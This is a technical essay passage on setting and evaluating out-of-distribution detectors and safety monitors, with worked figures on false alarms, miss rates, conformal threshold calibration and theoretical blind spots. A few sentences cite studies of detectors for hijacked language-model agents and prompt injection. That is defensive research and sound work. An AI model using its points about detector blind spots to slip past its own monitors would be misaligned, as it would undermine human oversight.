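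The formula gives an average, which doesn't show when the failures happen. Sixty undetected failures per million decisions is about one every 28 hours of driving. But if all the OOD inputs come from snow, and one hour in 1,000 is entirely snowy, the car makes 36 undetected harmful misreadings in that hour and none in the other 999. Yan and colleagues make the related point that the definitions of risk at one moment and risk over a whole operation must match, and that the calculation must account for dependence over time. The makers should therefore also limit the rate of undetected failures in the worst conditions in which they will let the car drive.

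### Counting misses on failures

The m in the formula is the miss rate for harmful failures on OOD inputs, but most benchmarks report the miss rate for all OOD inputs, which can be very different. In the invented case, the detector misses 200 of 1,000 OOD inputs. If the misses are spread evenly, 60 of them are harmful failures. If all 200 are harmful failures, the detector misses 67% of the harmful failures, more than three times as many as with an even spread. If the model handles all 200 safely, the detector misses no harmful failures.

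The bad case is realistic because the features a dog shares with cats, which lead a classifier to label it "cat", also tend to give it a low OOD score. To find m, testers must run the model on shifted inputs, pick out the harmful failures and count how many the detector flags. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) does this for a monitor of a neural network. In 100 difficult runs, the network broke its safety requirement 31 times with no internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. With only 31 failures, though, the true miss rate could be well above 2 in 31.

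In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) also measure detection on the component's failures. Their invented example is a component that recognises stop signs in Germany. It may miss a stop sign without warning at most 0.2% of the time, and its makers must show this with 99.99% confidence. Each row of the table adds one item to the calculation.

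| Item added | Highest failure rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
| Tests on German roads only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use falls outside the intended scope, and all of it counts as failure | 0.15% |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of failures within the scope | 0.21% |
| A satellite-position check catches 49.5% of use outside the scope | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The monitor in this example caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5%, but the calculation uses only 30% because the sample is small. Wrong labels offset the combined gain from both monitoring measures, because a mislabelled image can hide a real failure.

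No OOD detector appears in the table. Kläs and colleagues recommend using one but doubt that it should count towards a numerical target. Testers can measure its false alarms on ordinary data, but they can't justify a figure for its miss rate because they have no representative sample of everything outside the scope. The position check is different because its makers can estimate how often cars cross the border and how often the receiver detects it.

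This objection applies to the 20% in the invented case. The makers can use a miss rate from tests on snow and fog in the budget only for those conditions. For shifts that nobody has foreseen, the cautious value of m is 1, which assumes that the detector misses them all. The makers then have to keep those shifts rare or limit the harm they cause.

### Why most alarms are false

In the invented case, 800 of the 50,750 alarms, about 1 in 63, are for OOD inputs, and only 1 alarm in 211 stops a harmful failure. The detector flags 80% of OOD inputs and only 5% of ordinary ones, but there are 999 ordinary inputs for every OOD one.

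Published tests that contain about as many unusual cases as ordinary ones understate the share of alerts that would be false where unusual cases are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors of attacks on software agents that run on language models. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of runs. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 1 alert in 250 would be true. The detector also flagged 12% of plain harmless runs but 39% of those that were hard to tell from attacks. An out-of-distribution detector's measured false-alarm rate likewise depends on how many difficult but ordinary inputs the test includes.

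The share of alarms that are correct, known as precision, can't be carried over from a test to the road because it depends on how common the target is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) applies one detector to three pools of data. In two of them, the target made up 82% and 100% of cases, and average precision was about 95%. In the third it made up 10.5%, and precision fell to 18%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% from the detector's error rates and the share of targets in that pool. Makers can make the same prediction before deployment if they know their detector's error rates and the share of OOD inputs on the road.

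The actual false alarm rate may also be higher than 5%. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that detectors with thresholds set from training data raised false alarms at 1.94 times the intended rate, because new ordinary data differed slightly from the training data. At that rate, only 1 in 122 alarms in the invented case would be for an OOD input.

### When acting on an alarm pays

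A gate can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false. Let q be the share of alarms on which the fallback prevents a harmful failure, L the cost of such a failure, and c the cost of a needless fallback. Acting on an alarm saves L with probability q and wastes c with probability 1 − q. It pays on average when

q · L > (1 − q) · c

or, equivalently, when L / c is greater than (1 − q) / q. In the invented case, 240 alarms prevent a failure and 50,510 do not. Acting therefore pays if one failure costs more than about 210 needless fallbacks. If a failure means a crash and a fallback means slowing down for a few seconds, it probably does.

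This calculation counts only failures on OOD inputs. If the gate also stops some misreadings of ordinary signs, the figure falls. The calculation also assumes that the detector flags OOD inputs equally often whether or not the model fails on them, and that the fallback always prevents the harm. If the fallback works only half the time, a failure has to be about 420 times as bad as a needless fallback. With a fallback that always works and the higher false-alarm rate from *Self-Poisoning*, the figure is about 406.

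The harm from a needless fallback isn't always small either. If one in 200 needless brakings caused a crash as bad as the one the gate was meant to prevent, this gate would do more harm than good. A later section uses the same comparison to work out a break-even false-alarm rate for robots.

The figure of 210 is an average over all alarms, whereas the threshold should depend on the weakest ones. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a single input x. The gate should reject it when

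r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · s / (1 − s) · g(x) > ε₁

In this rule, r(x) is the expected loss from accepting the model's answer if the input is ordinary, and g(x) is the input's likelihood among OOD inputs divided by its likelihood among ordinary ones. The losses are ε₁ for rejecting an ordinary input, ε₂ for accepting an OOD one and ε₃ for rejecting an OOD one.

Suppose a needless fallback carries a loss of 1 and a failure a loss of 210. Accepting an OOD input then has an expected loss of 63, because the model fails on 30% of them, and rejecting one has an expected loss of 0.7, because 70% needed no fallback. For an input that the model would surely read correctly if it were ordinary, r(x) is 0, and rejecting it reduces the expected loss only if g(x) is above 16. The gate flags 80% of OOD inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, so an alarm is 16 times as likely on an OOD input as on an ordinary one. But an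 input that barely crosses the threshold is usually weaker evidence of an OOD input than the average alarm. With these losses, the operator would therefore do better to raise the threshold and drop the weakest alarms.

The right threshold also changes with the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) restates an older result, Chow's rule, which sets the threshold by dividing the cost of a false alarm by the cost of a miss. A car's gate should trigger more easily at motorway speed than in a car park, and *Removable Defects* calls a system "mis-built" if its threshold can't be adjusted this way.

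Franc and colleagues admit that the costs are hard to state, since a crash and a delay have no common unit. The makers can instead fix the smallest share of ordinary inputs that the gate must accept and the largest share of OOD inputs that it may accept. Of the gates that meet both limits, they then choose the one that leaves the fewest errors among the accepted ordinary inputs. They don't need to know how common OOD inputs are for this. These limits can rule out a detector that looks good on a benchmark. In one test on artificial data, a method tied for the best score on a common metric, but it could not accept 70% of ordinary inputs without accepting more than 20% of OOD inputs.

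Both versions of the rule combine two reasons to reject an input: it may be OOD, or it may be an ordinary input that the model is likely to misclassify. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also treats these reasons separately, and its method lets the user set the penalty for missing an OOD input.

The ARAIM TSG, a technical group that specifies a satellite-navigation monitor for aircraft receivers, starts from a limit of 8 in a million per 15 seconds on the risk of losing guidance and allots part of it to false alarms. A car's sign reader that checks 600 signs an hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce false alarms at roughly 15,000 times that entire limit. A car can tolerate more interruptions than an aircraft on its final approach, but 5% is a convention for comparing detectors, and no one should treat it as a safety requirement.

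### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare gates on a real task, testers need to measure their benefit and their cost together. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect model.
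- Availability cost is how much of its task the system fails to do because of the monitor.

For a model that is either right or wrong on each input, safety gain is the share of all test inputs that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Dividing residual hazard by that error rate gives the miss rate for model errors, so if the model rarely errs, the miss rate can be high even when residual hazard is small.

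This simple version treats all errors as equally dangerous, although reading a stop sign as a speed limit is far worse than reading a limit of 30 as 20. It also ignores what happens after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues show how much this matters by simulating a car that has to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran the scenario 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, rain and sun flare.

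The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors in individual frames and reduced availability by 6.5%. Over whole drives, it prevented only half of the accidents, and availability fell by 80% because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. In another experiment, where a drone had to find a place for an emergency landing, false alarms reduced safety as well as availability, because rejecting a good landing zone could leave the drone with nowhere else safe to land.

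The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes the general method, in which testers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then compare the accidents avoided with the needless interventions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a driving monitor.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

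Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their camera-based landing system, in which a small neural network draws a box around the runway. They removed the training images that fell outside the ODD and split the rest by runway, because pictures of the same runway are nearly identical. This left 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 further runways, each showing one runway. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed the box inaccurately or drew a box where there was no runway.

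They then added three monitors in sequence:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach path. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway.
- The OOD monitor measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training images.
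- The model-scope monitor looks for signs of a model error. Like Outside-the-Box, it rejects a detection whose internal values fall outside the ranges recorded in training, here for correct detections only.

All figures in the table are percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the published results, is the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

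| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| ODD + model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 5.6 |
| OOD + model scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 5.5 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

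Together, the monitors cut the share of all images that were misclassified and let through from 20.2% to 10.5%, while wrongly rejecting another 31.1%. Most of that reduction came from rejecting so many images, since rejecting as many at random would have achieved 8.2 of the 9.7 percentage points. Among the images the monitors accepted, the network was still wrong on 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

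Random monitors would seldom reject the same images, so their combined gain would be close to the sum of their separate gains. The similar result that Dario and colleagues report therefore doesn't by itself show that their monitors complement each other, as they take it to. Used alone, only the model-scope monitor clearly did better than chance, with almost twice the gain of random rejection. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the share of rejected images from 27.7% to 40.8% but left the error rate among accepted images at about 17.6%.

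The scoring overstates how much availability the ODD monitor loses. When the aircraft is outside the approved approach path, the monitor is right to reject the image even if the network has found the runway, but the measure counts that rejection as lost availability. This does not explain the OOD monitor's lost availability on this test, although that monitor is mainly meant to catch degraded images, which the second experiment supplied.

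For that experiment, Dario and colleagues applied brightening, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise (random speckle) to every test image, each at three strengths. They left out the ODD monitor because the aircraft's position stayed the same. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Model errors | OOD monitor: residual hazard | OOD monitor: availability cost | Model scope: residual hazard | Model scope: availability cost |
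|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 28.0 | 11.4 |
| Severe noise | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |
| Mild fog | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1 | 0.0 | 57.9 | 32.7 | 11.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

Under mild noise, the OOD monitor missed no errors because it rejected 99.8% of the images, but the network was right on about two thirds of them. Rejecting everything is much easier to justify under severe noise, where the network was wrong on more than 80% of the images. The monitor's success also depended on the kind of corruption. It missed 85% of the errors under medium frosted blur, which evidently changed the four image properties too little.

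The model-scope monitor did worse than chance under severe noise, flagging 6% of the images that the network got wrong and 46% of those it got right. A likely reason is that the monitor checks the network's detections, so it has nothing to check when the network finds no runway. Failing to detect the runway is the failure that matters most here, so a monitor of this design needs a separate alarm for images with no detections.

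Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. The main obstacle is the wrongful rejection of clean images. If mild noise affects one image in 1,000, rejecting all the noisy images reduces availability by less than 0.1%, whereas the three monitors together wrongly rejected 31.1% of the images in the uncorrupted test.

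## Choosing a threshold before the threat is known

A limit on misses or false alarms has no effect until someone chooses a threshold, the score at which the detector raises its alarm. AUROC doesn't help with this choice because it depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves AUROC unchanged, but the threshold must also double to flag the same inputs.

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two public fire and smoke detectors that use camera images. Both separated images with fire or smoke from other images almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995. At a threshold of 0.5, a common default, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To miss only 5%, they needed thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42, respectively. Finding these thresholds required labelled images of fire and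 smoke. A team guarding against unknown conditions has no such images of the threat, so it usually starts from ordinary data.

### Setting a threshold from ordinary data

Ordinary data can fix the false-alarm rate. The standard procedure is called conformal calibration:

1. Set aside a calibration set of n ordinary inputs that played no part in training the model or the detector.
2. Compute the OOD score of each one and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
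3. Choose the largest acceptable false-alarm rate, α, and compute k = (n + 1)α, rounded down.
4. Use the k-th highest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm on any new input that scores above it.

With 99 calibration images and a 5% limit, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. A new ordinary image brings the number of scores to 100. If it comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and raising an alarm. This holds for any detector, even a poor one, as long as the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely.

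Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, write the same rule as a p-value. With s(x) for the score of input x, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and the gate raises an alarm when p(x) ≤ α. The added 1 counts the new input itself. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, leaves out this correction and so describes its error level as approximate. The p-value can never fall below 1/(n + 1), so 99 images can't support a limit below 1%. With a lower limit, k would be 0 and the gate would never raise an alarm. A car that reads 600 signs an hour and may have one false alarm an hour needs at least 599 calibration images.

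### One calibration set can mislead

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that a team might have collected. As Bates and colleagues point out, it describes how the method works for many teams with different data, which says little about one team with one data set. For a given calibration set, the realised false-alarm rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution if the cases are independent and the scores have no ties. When (n + 1)α is a whole number, its standard deviation is

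√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2))

Reehorst and Schniter (2025) use this distribution to give a stronger guarantee in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. They lower k until there is a small enough chance of drawing a calibration set that gives a false-alarm rate above α. The table shows both versions for a 5% limit.

| | 99 calibration cases | 999 calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 5% on average | 5th-highest score | 50th-highest score |
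| Standard deviation of the realised rate | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Threshold for 90% confidence of at most 5% | 2nd-highest score | 41st-highest score |
| Average false-alarm rate at that threshold | 2.0% | 4.1% |

At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the sign reader's gate should raise about 30 false alarms an hour. With 99 calibration cases, the range within one standard deviation is 17 to 43 an hour, and about one calibration set in ten gives a false-alarm rate above 8%. The stronger guarantee removes most of this risk, but it raises the threshold, so the gate misses more of the inputs it should catch. With 999 cases, the increase in misses is much smaller.

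Small limits need far more data, because the relative spread shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα). A team needs about 50,000 cases to hold a 0.1% limit as tightly, in relative terms, as 999 cases hold a 5% limit. A team that might move the threshold later also needs a bound that covers every threshold at once. Bates and colleagues provide one that turns a p-value of 2.5% into 3.8% with 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence.

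These counts assume independent cases, but a thousand frames from one drive are far from independent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore calibrates on a robot's whole runs, so its limit applies to the chance of any false alarm during a successful run. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) also calibrates on whole runs. The makers of the sign reader would likewise count drives rather than frames.

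The limit holds only for new inputs from the same source as the calibration set. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, thresholds set on held-out data from the same source as the test inputs kept the false-alarm rate at the intended 10%, while thresholds set on training data nearly doubled it. A later section describes a robot monitor whose false-alarm rate also did not hold under new conditions.

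The false-alarm limit also applies to each detector separately, as *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) notes about its own three detectors. If each of three detectors has a 5% limit and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 15%.

### Why a false-alarm limit says nothing about misses

A gate that flags 5% of inputs at random meets a 5% false-alarm limit but misses 95% of threats. This can happen because the proof of the false-alarm limit does not depend on how well the detector separates unusual inputs from ordinary ones, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains.

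Some real detectors come close to this useless gate. *TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for neural networks on small devices. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, its reference detector, a Mahalanobis score on eight features, caught 4.9% of OOD images of house numbers. Using 232 features raised this to only 5.4%.

The miss rate also depends on the threat, even for one detector at one threshold. Reehorst and Schniter's best detector on CIFAR-10 caught 99.3% of the house numbers at a 5% false alarm rate. At the same threshold, it caught 54.3% of images from CIFAR-100, which look much more like CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary data were identical in both tests, so nobody could have predicted the difference from those data alone.

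Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in what they miss, as the first section showed, and a strict false-alarm limit can widen the difference. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated two detectors that both had an AUROC of 0.9. The table gives the share of threats each would catch, calculated from the simulation's distributions.

| False-alarm rate | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
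|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 72% |
| 1% | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 55% |

Detector A gives most threats a fairly high score but very few an extreme one, so it misses almost all of them when the limit on false alarms is tight. In the simulation, threats made up 5% of each batch of 1,000 inputs, and the threshold was set to keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms. With 1,000 calibration cases, A found 0.02% of the threats and B found 49.5%, and both met the limit on false alarms.

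### Tuning on examples of expected threats

A team that can name some threats can collect examples and use them to choose the threshold. The usual method is to try every score in a labelled tuning set as the threshold and keep the one that does best on some measure. The chosen threshold depends on both the measure and the tuning set.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports the main controlled experiment on this. They combined three image collections, two networks and four scores (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box) into 24 monitors. They tested each monitor against nine threats of the kinds Guérin and colleagues used: new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. The monitors had to catch the network's errors, whether or not the image was OOD.

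For each monitor and threat, Dang and colleagues chose thresholds on four tuning sets. One held only ordinary images. The others added the threat used in the test, the eight other threats, or all nine. The ordinary images were labelled, so even the set without threats included some known errors that could be used to choose a threshold. They then tested each threshold on new images, both ordinary ones and ones with the test threat.

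They began with a common measure, F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of errors caught). In 116 of 864 runs, the threshold chosen using F1 rejected every test image. F1 does not count correct answers that are accepted. If errors make up 90% of a tuning set, rejecting everything gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95, and few sensible thresholds score higher.

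Two changes fixed this. Dang and colleagues either duplicated images from the rarer group until errors and correct answers were roughly balanced, or replaced F1 with the g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of correct answers accepted)

Rejecting everything has a g-mean of 0. F1 with balancing led to more cautious gates, and the g-mean led to gates that interrupted less.

Tuning on the actual threat worked best with both balanced F1 and the g-mean. Tuning on ordinary images plus the eight other threats worked better than tuning on ordinary images alone under balanced F1, but worse under the g-mean. When Dang and colleagues compared the better version of each of these two approaches, ordinary images alone scored higher on the g-mean and tied on F1. Adding the actual threat to a tuning set that already contained the other eight made no significant difference, because the other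 eight outweighed it.

One example is a Mahalanobis monitor under one kind of adversarial attack. The differences between tuning sets are larger here than usual, because the case was chosen for how much the tuning set mattered. The AUROC was 0.848 throughout.

| Tuning set | Measure | Errors caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | Balanced F1 | 97% | 55% |
| Ordinary only | g-mean | 91% | 68% |
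| With the actual threat | Balanced F1 | 91% | 68% |
| With the actual threat | g-mean | 88% | 71% |
| With eight other threats | Balanced F1 | 94% | 65% |
| With eight other threats | g-mean | 61% | 84% |

The gate misses 39% of errors in the last row, compared with 3% in the first. The unrelated threats included heavily altered images on which the network was still correct. These images had high scores, so choosing the threshold by g-mean raised it to let them through.

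When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning the threshold on ordinary images with the g-mean. The g-mean weighs missed errors and needless rejections equally, even if one does more harm, so a team that has a hazard budget for its safety gate should apply its own limits instead. The experiment also used two halves of one collection of ordinary images for tuning and testing, so it could not show what happens when ordinary conditions drift.

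*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also supports the warning about unknown threats, though it did not repeat the comparison of tuning sets. It tested detectors of text written to hijack a language model, choosing each threshold on validation data and keeping it fixed for unfamiliar kinds of text. No family of detectors was best in every setting, and the detectors that were best at ranking attacks above harmless text were not always the best at low false-alarm rates.

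### Guaranteeing a miss rate

The team can also use labelled threats to guarantee a limit on misses. It repeats conformal calibration with threats in place of ordinary inputs and takes the k-th lowest score as the threshold, raising an alarm at or above it. Here k = (n + 1)α rounded down, where n is the number of labelled threats and α is the limit on misses. With 99 labelled threats and a 5% limit, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new threat of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below it.

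Sandireddy set thresholds for the fire detectors this way, drawing 200 random splits of the images into calibration and test halves. The average miss rate met limits of 10%, 5% and 1% for both detectors. At the 5% limit, false alarms stayed between 1.2% and 3.0%, depending on the detector and on how it combined evidence within an image. At the 1% limit, they rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%. In some images the detector had not found even a faint candidate, and only a gate that flags every image would catch those.

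Misses are not equally harmful, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of different sizes. Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on labelled case i when the threshold is t, and let B be the largest possible loss. The team picks the highest threshold for which

(L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B accounts for the worst possible loss on the next case. Suppose the sign reader's makers assign a loss of 1 to an undetected misreading of 60 as 80, and 0.25 to an undetected misreading of 60 as 70. They have 199 labelled misreadings and want an average loss of at most 0.05. The total loss on those cases can be at most 0.05 × 200 − 1 = 9, so the gate may let through nine serious misreadings or 36 mild ones. With fewer than 19 labelled cases, no threshold satisfies the formula, and the gate has to flag every input.

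*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists the conditions on the loss: it must be bounded, never rise when the gate becomes more cautious, and meet the target when the gate is as cautious as possible. A loss that counted both misreadings and crashes from needless braking would break the second condition, because a more cautious gate brakes more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the true average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. The makers should therefore set a separate limit for each harm.

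*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the guarantee averages over both the calibration set and the new case. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues apply a high-probability version of the guarantee to the output of language models. Both versions cover only threats that come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

Even within that mix, the miss rate for one kind of threat can exceed the limit. At Sandireddy's 5% limit, the detectors missed more than 8% of images showing smoke without fire, but almost perfect results on images showing both kept the average down. Smoke without flames is often the first sign of a fire. For a gate, the team should calibrate a separate threshold for each named threat and use the lowest.

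That threshold may conflict with the limit on false alarms. Suppose the false-alarm limit requires a threshold of at least 12, the limit on misses in snow allows at most 14, and the limit on misses in fog allows at most 9. Any threshold from 12 to 14 meets both limits for snow, but no threshold meets both for fog. The makers have to improve the detector, accept more false alarms or remove fog from the ODD. A threat that nobody has named has no labelled cases, and so no limit on misses.

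### Weighting the calibration data

If the conditions of use differ from the calibration set in a known way, the team can reweight the calibration cases. Each case x gets the weight

w(x) = (how common x is in use) / (how common x is in the calibration set)

and the p-value adds up weights where it previously counted cases:

p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration cases with scores ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration cases)

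Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration images show wet roads, but half of the car's driving is in the wet. Each wet image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each dry one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The gate then has the right average false-alarm rate for the wetter mix, but the threshold is less precise because the 100 wet images carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 1,000 to about 360.

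According to Hennhöfer and Preisach, this requires every kind of ordinary input seen in use to occur in the calibration set too, since no weight can make up for having no pictures of snow. The weights must also be correct, but in practice the team estimates them. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) warns that results can vary greatly from sample to sample when the weights have no upper bound. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that teams almost always estimate the weights partly from the calibration inputs, so the weights and the scores are not independent. This dependence is not always harmful, and in one of the paper's examples, estimated weights gave a less variable result than the true ones.

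Large errors in the weights can allow a larger share of alarms to be false. Hennhöfer and Preisach cite a bound for a related method that limits this share. Under that bound, a 10% limit can rise to about 22% if the estimated weights can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that weighting also works for conformal risk control, so a team with labelled examples of light and heavy fog can prepare for a winter with more heavy fog. For an arbitrary shift, they prove only a limit on how far the average loss can exceed its target. That limit grows with the distance between the old and new distributions, which nobody can measure for a threat that has not yet appeared.

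### Adapting the threshold in use

The remaining option is to keep adjusting the detector after deployment. Lin and colleagues' racing-car monitor did this by checking its predictions against what happened next, but a sign reader gets no such feedback. Some detectors therefore learn from their own decisions without labels to confirm them, for example by storing the inputs they classified as OOD and comparing later inputs with them.

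*Self-Poisoning* found that this can badly degrade a detector. When OOD inputs were rare and came in bursts, the detector stored slightly odd ordinary inputs during the long gaps between bursts. More than 90% of its "OOD" store was soon ordinary inputs, and its AUROC fell by 0.163 on average compared with the same detector left unchanged. Checking every candidate against a fixed reserve of ordinary data prevented this, but did not make the detector better at separating OOD inputs from ordinary ones.

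The paper also proposes a way to reset only the threshold, using the unlabelled inputs that arrive in use. The method estimates an upper limit on the share of OOD inputs among them and sets the threshold cautiously enough to allow for that share. It kept false alarms under the 10% limit in all 1,695 test cases with drift. In a typical case, the detector caught about two thirds as many OOD inputs as it would have with a threshold set from correctly labelled current data. The method assumes that OOD inputs can be distinguished from ordinary inputs that have drifted.

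Without that assumption, a further theorem limits the share of OOD inputs that any label-free method can catch. Suppose 50 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ordinary inputs. Of the 950 ordinary inputs, 95 fall in that group, so 145 inputs look alike. The same 1,000 inputs could also have come from a case with no OOD inputs, in which ordinary conditions had drifted and made odd-looking inputs more common. A 10% limit on false alarms would then allow at most 100 alarms. No label-free method can distinguish these cases, so it can flag at most 100 of the 145 inputs and, on average, catch no more than 69% of the OOD inputs. To do better, someone has to label a sample of the odd inputs.

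## Testing on shifts the detector has not seen

With labelled examples of a threat, a team can limit the detector's miss rate for that threat but not for others. To find out how the detector handles other shifts, the team has to test it on shifts that were not used to design it. No such test can be complete, because for every detector that accepts some inputs, there are shifts it would miss.

### Why every detector has a blind spot

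If a detector accepts every input in some region, it has a 100% miss rate on any distribution that differs from the reference data but lies wholly inside that region. Some of these distributions are harmless, such as a road where every sign is a clean 60. Others are dangerous, because a new type of sign may produce features that fall among those of familiar signs, in which case the sign reader misreads every new sign and the detector raises no alarm.

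A different distribution can even give exactly the same spread of scores as ordinary data. Suppose speed-limit signs for 60 and 80 tend to get the same scores, and the road authority replaces every 60 with an 80. The spread of scores does not change, so a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate still flags 5% of the signs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2021 theorem by Lily Zhang and colleagues that such a distribution exists whenever different inputs can share a score. Practically any score that reduces an image to one number meets this condition.

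Jaziri and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs of new distributions that the score can't distinguish from ordinary data or from each other. They propose computing many measurements per image instead of one. This shrinks the blind spot but can't remove it, because the same construction works whenever different images can have the same list of measurements.

### When ordinary data are enough

A team might hope that with enough ordinary data the blind spot would stop mattering. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, work out when that hope is justified. In their setting, a training method sees only ordinary data and picks a detector h from a fixed family, such as all networks of a certain size. If a share α of the inputs in use are OOD, the detector's error is

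R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in is its error rate on ordinary inputs and R_out is its miss rate on OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable if the error of the chosen detector approaches the best in the family as the training set grows. The rate of improvement must hold for every pair of ordinary and OOD distributions that the team wants to cover.

They prove that this requires

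min R = (1 − α) · min R_in + α · min R_out

where each minimum is over all detectors in the family. In words, one detector must do as well on the mixture as two specialists, one chosen only for ordinary inputs and one only for OOD inputs.

Any overlap between the two distributions can break this condition. Suppose blank frames make up 10% of ordinary images and 50% of OOD images, and everything else is easy to separate. A detector that accepts everything has an R_in of 0, and one that rejects everything has an R_out of 0, so the right-hand side is 0. But a single detector must either accept blank frames, for a total risk of 0.5α, or reject them, for a total risk of 0.1(1 − α). Accepting them is better if fewer than one input in six is OOD. The training images contain no information about α, so collecting more of them can't show which choice is better.

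Therefore, no method can learn to detect OOD inputs if any pair of distributions is possible. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem that applies to the usual detectors even when the distributions do not overlap. It covers families of detectors with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family can divide into "accept" and "reject" in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough to guarantee learning in ordinary supervised learning, but not in OOD detection if, for every input, the family includes a detector that rejects it, and if there is no limit to the number of inputs a detector can accept. Similar theorems hold when the aim is a high AUROC.

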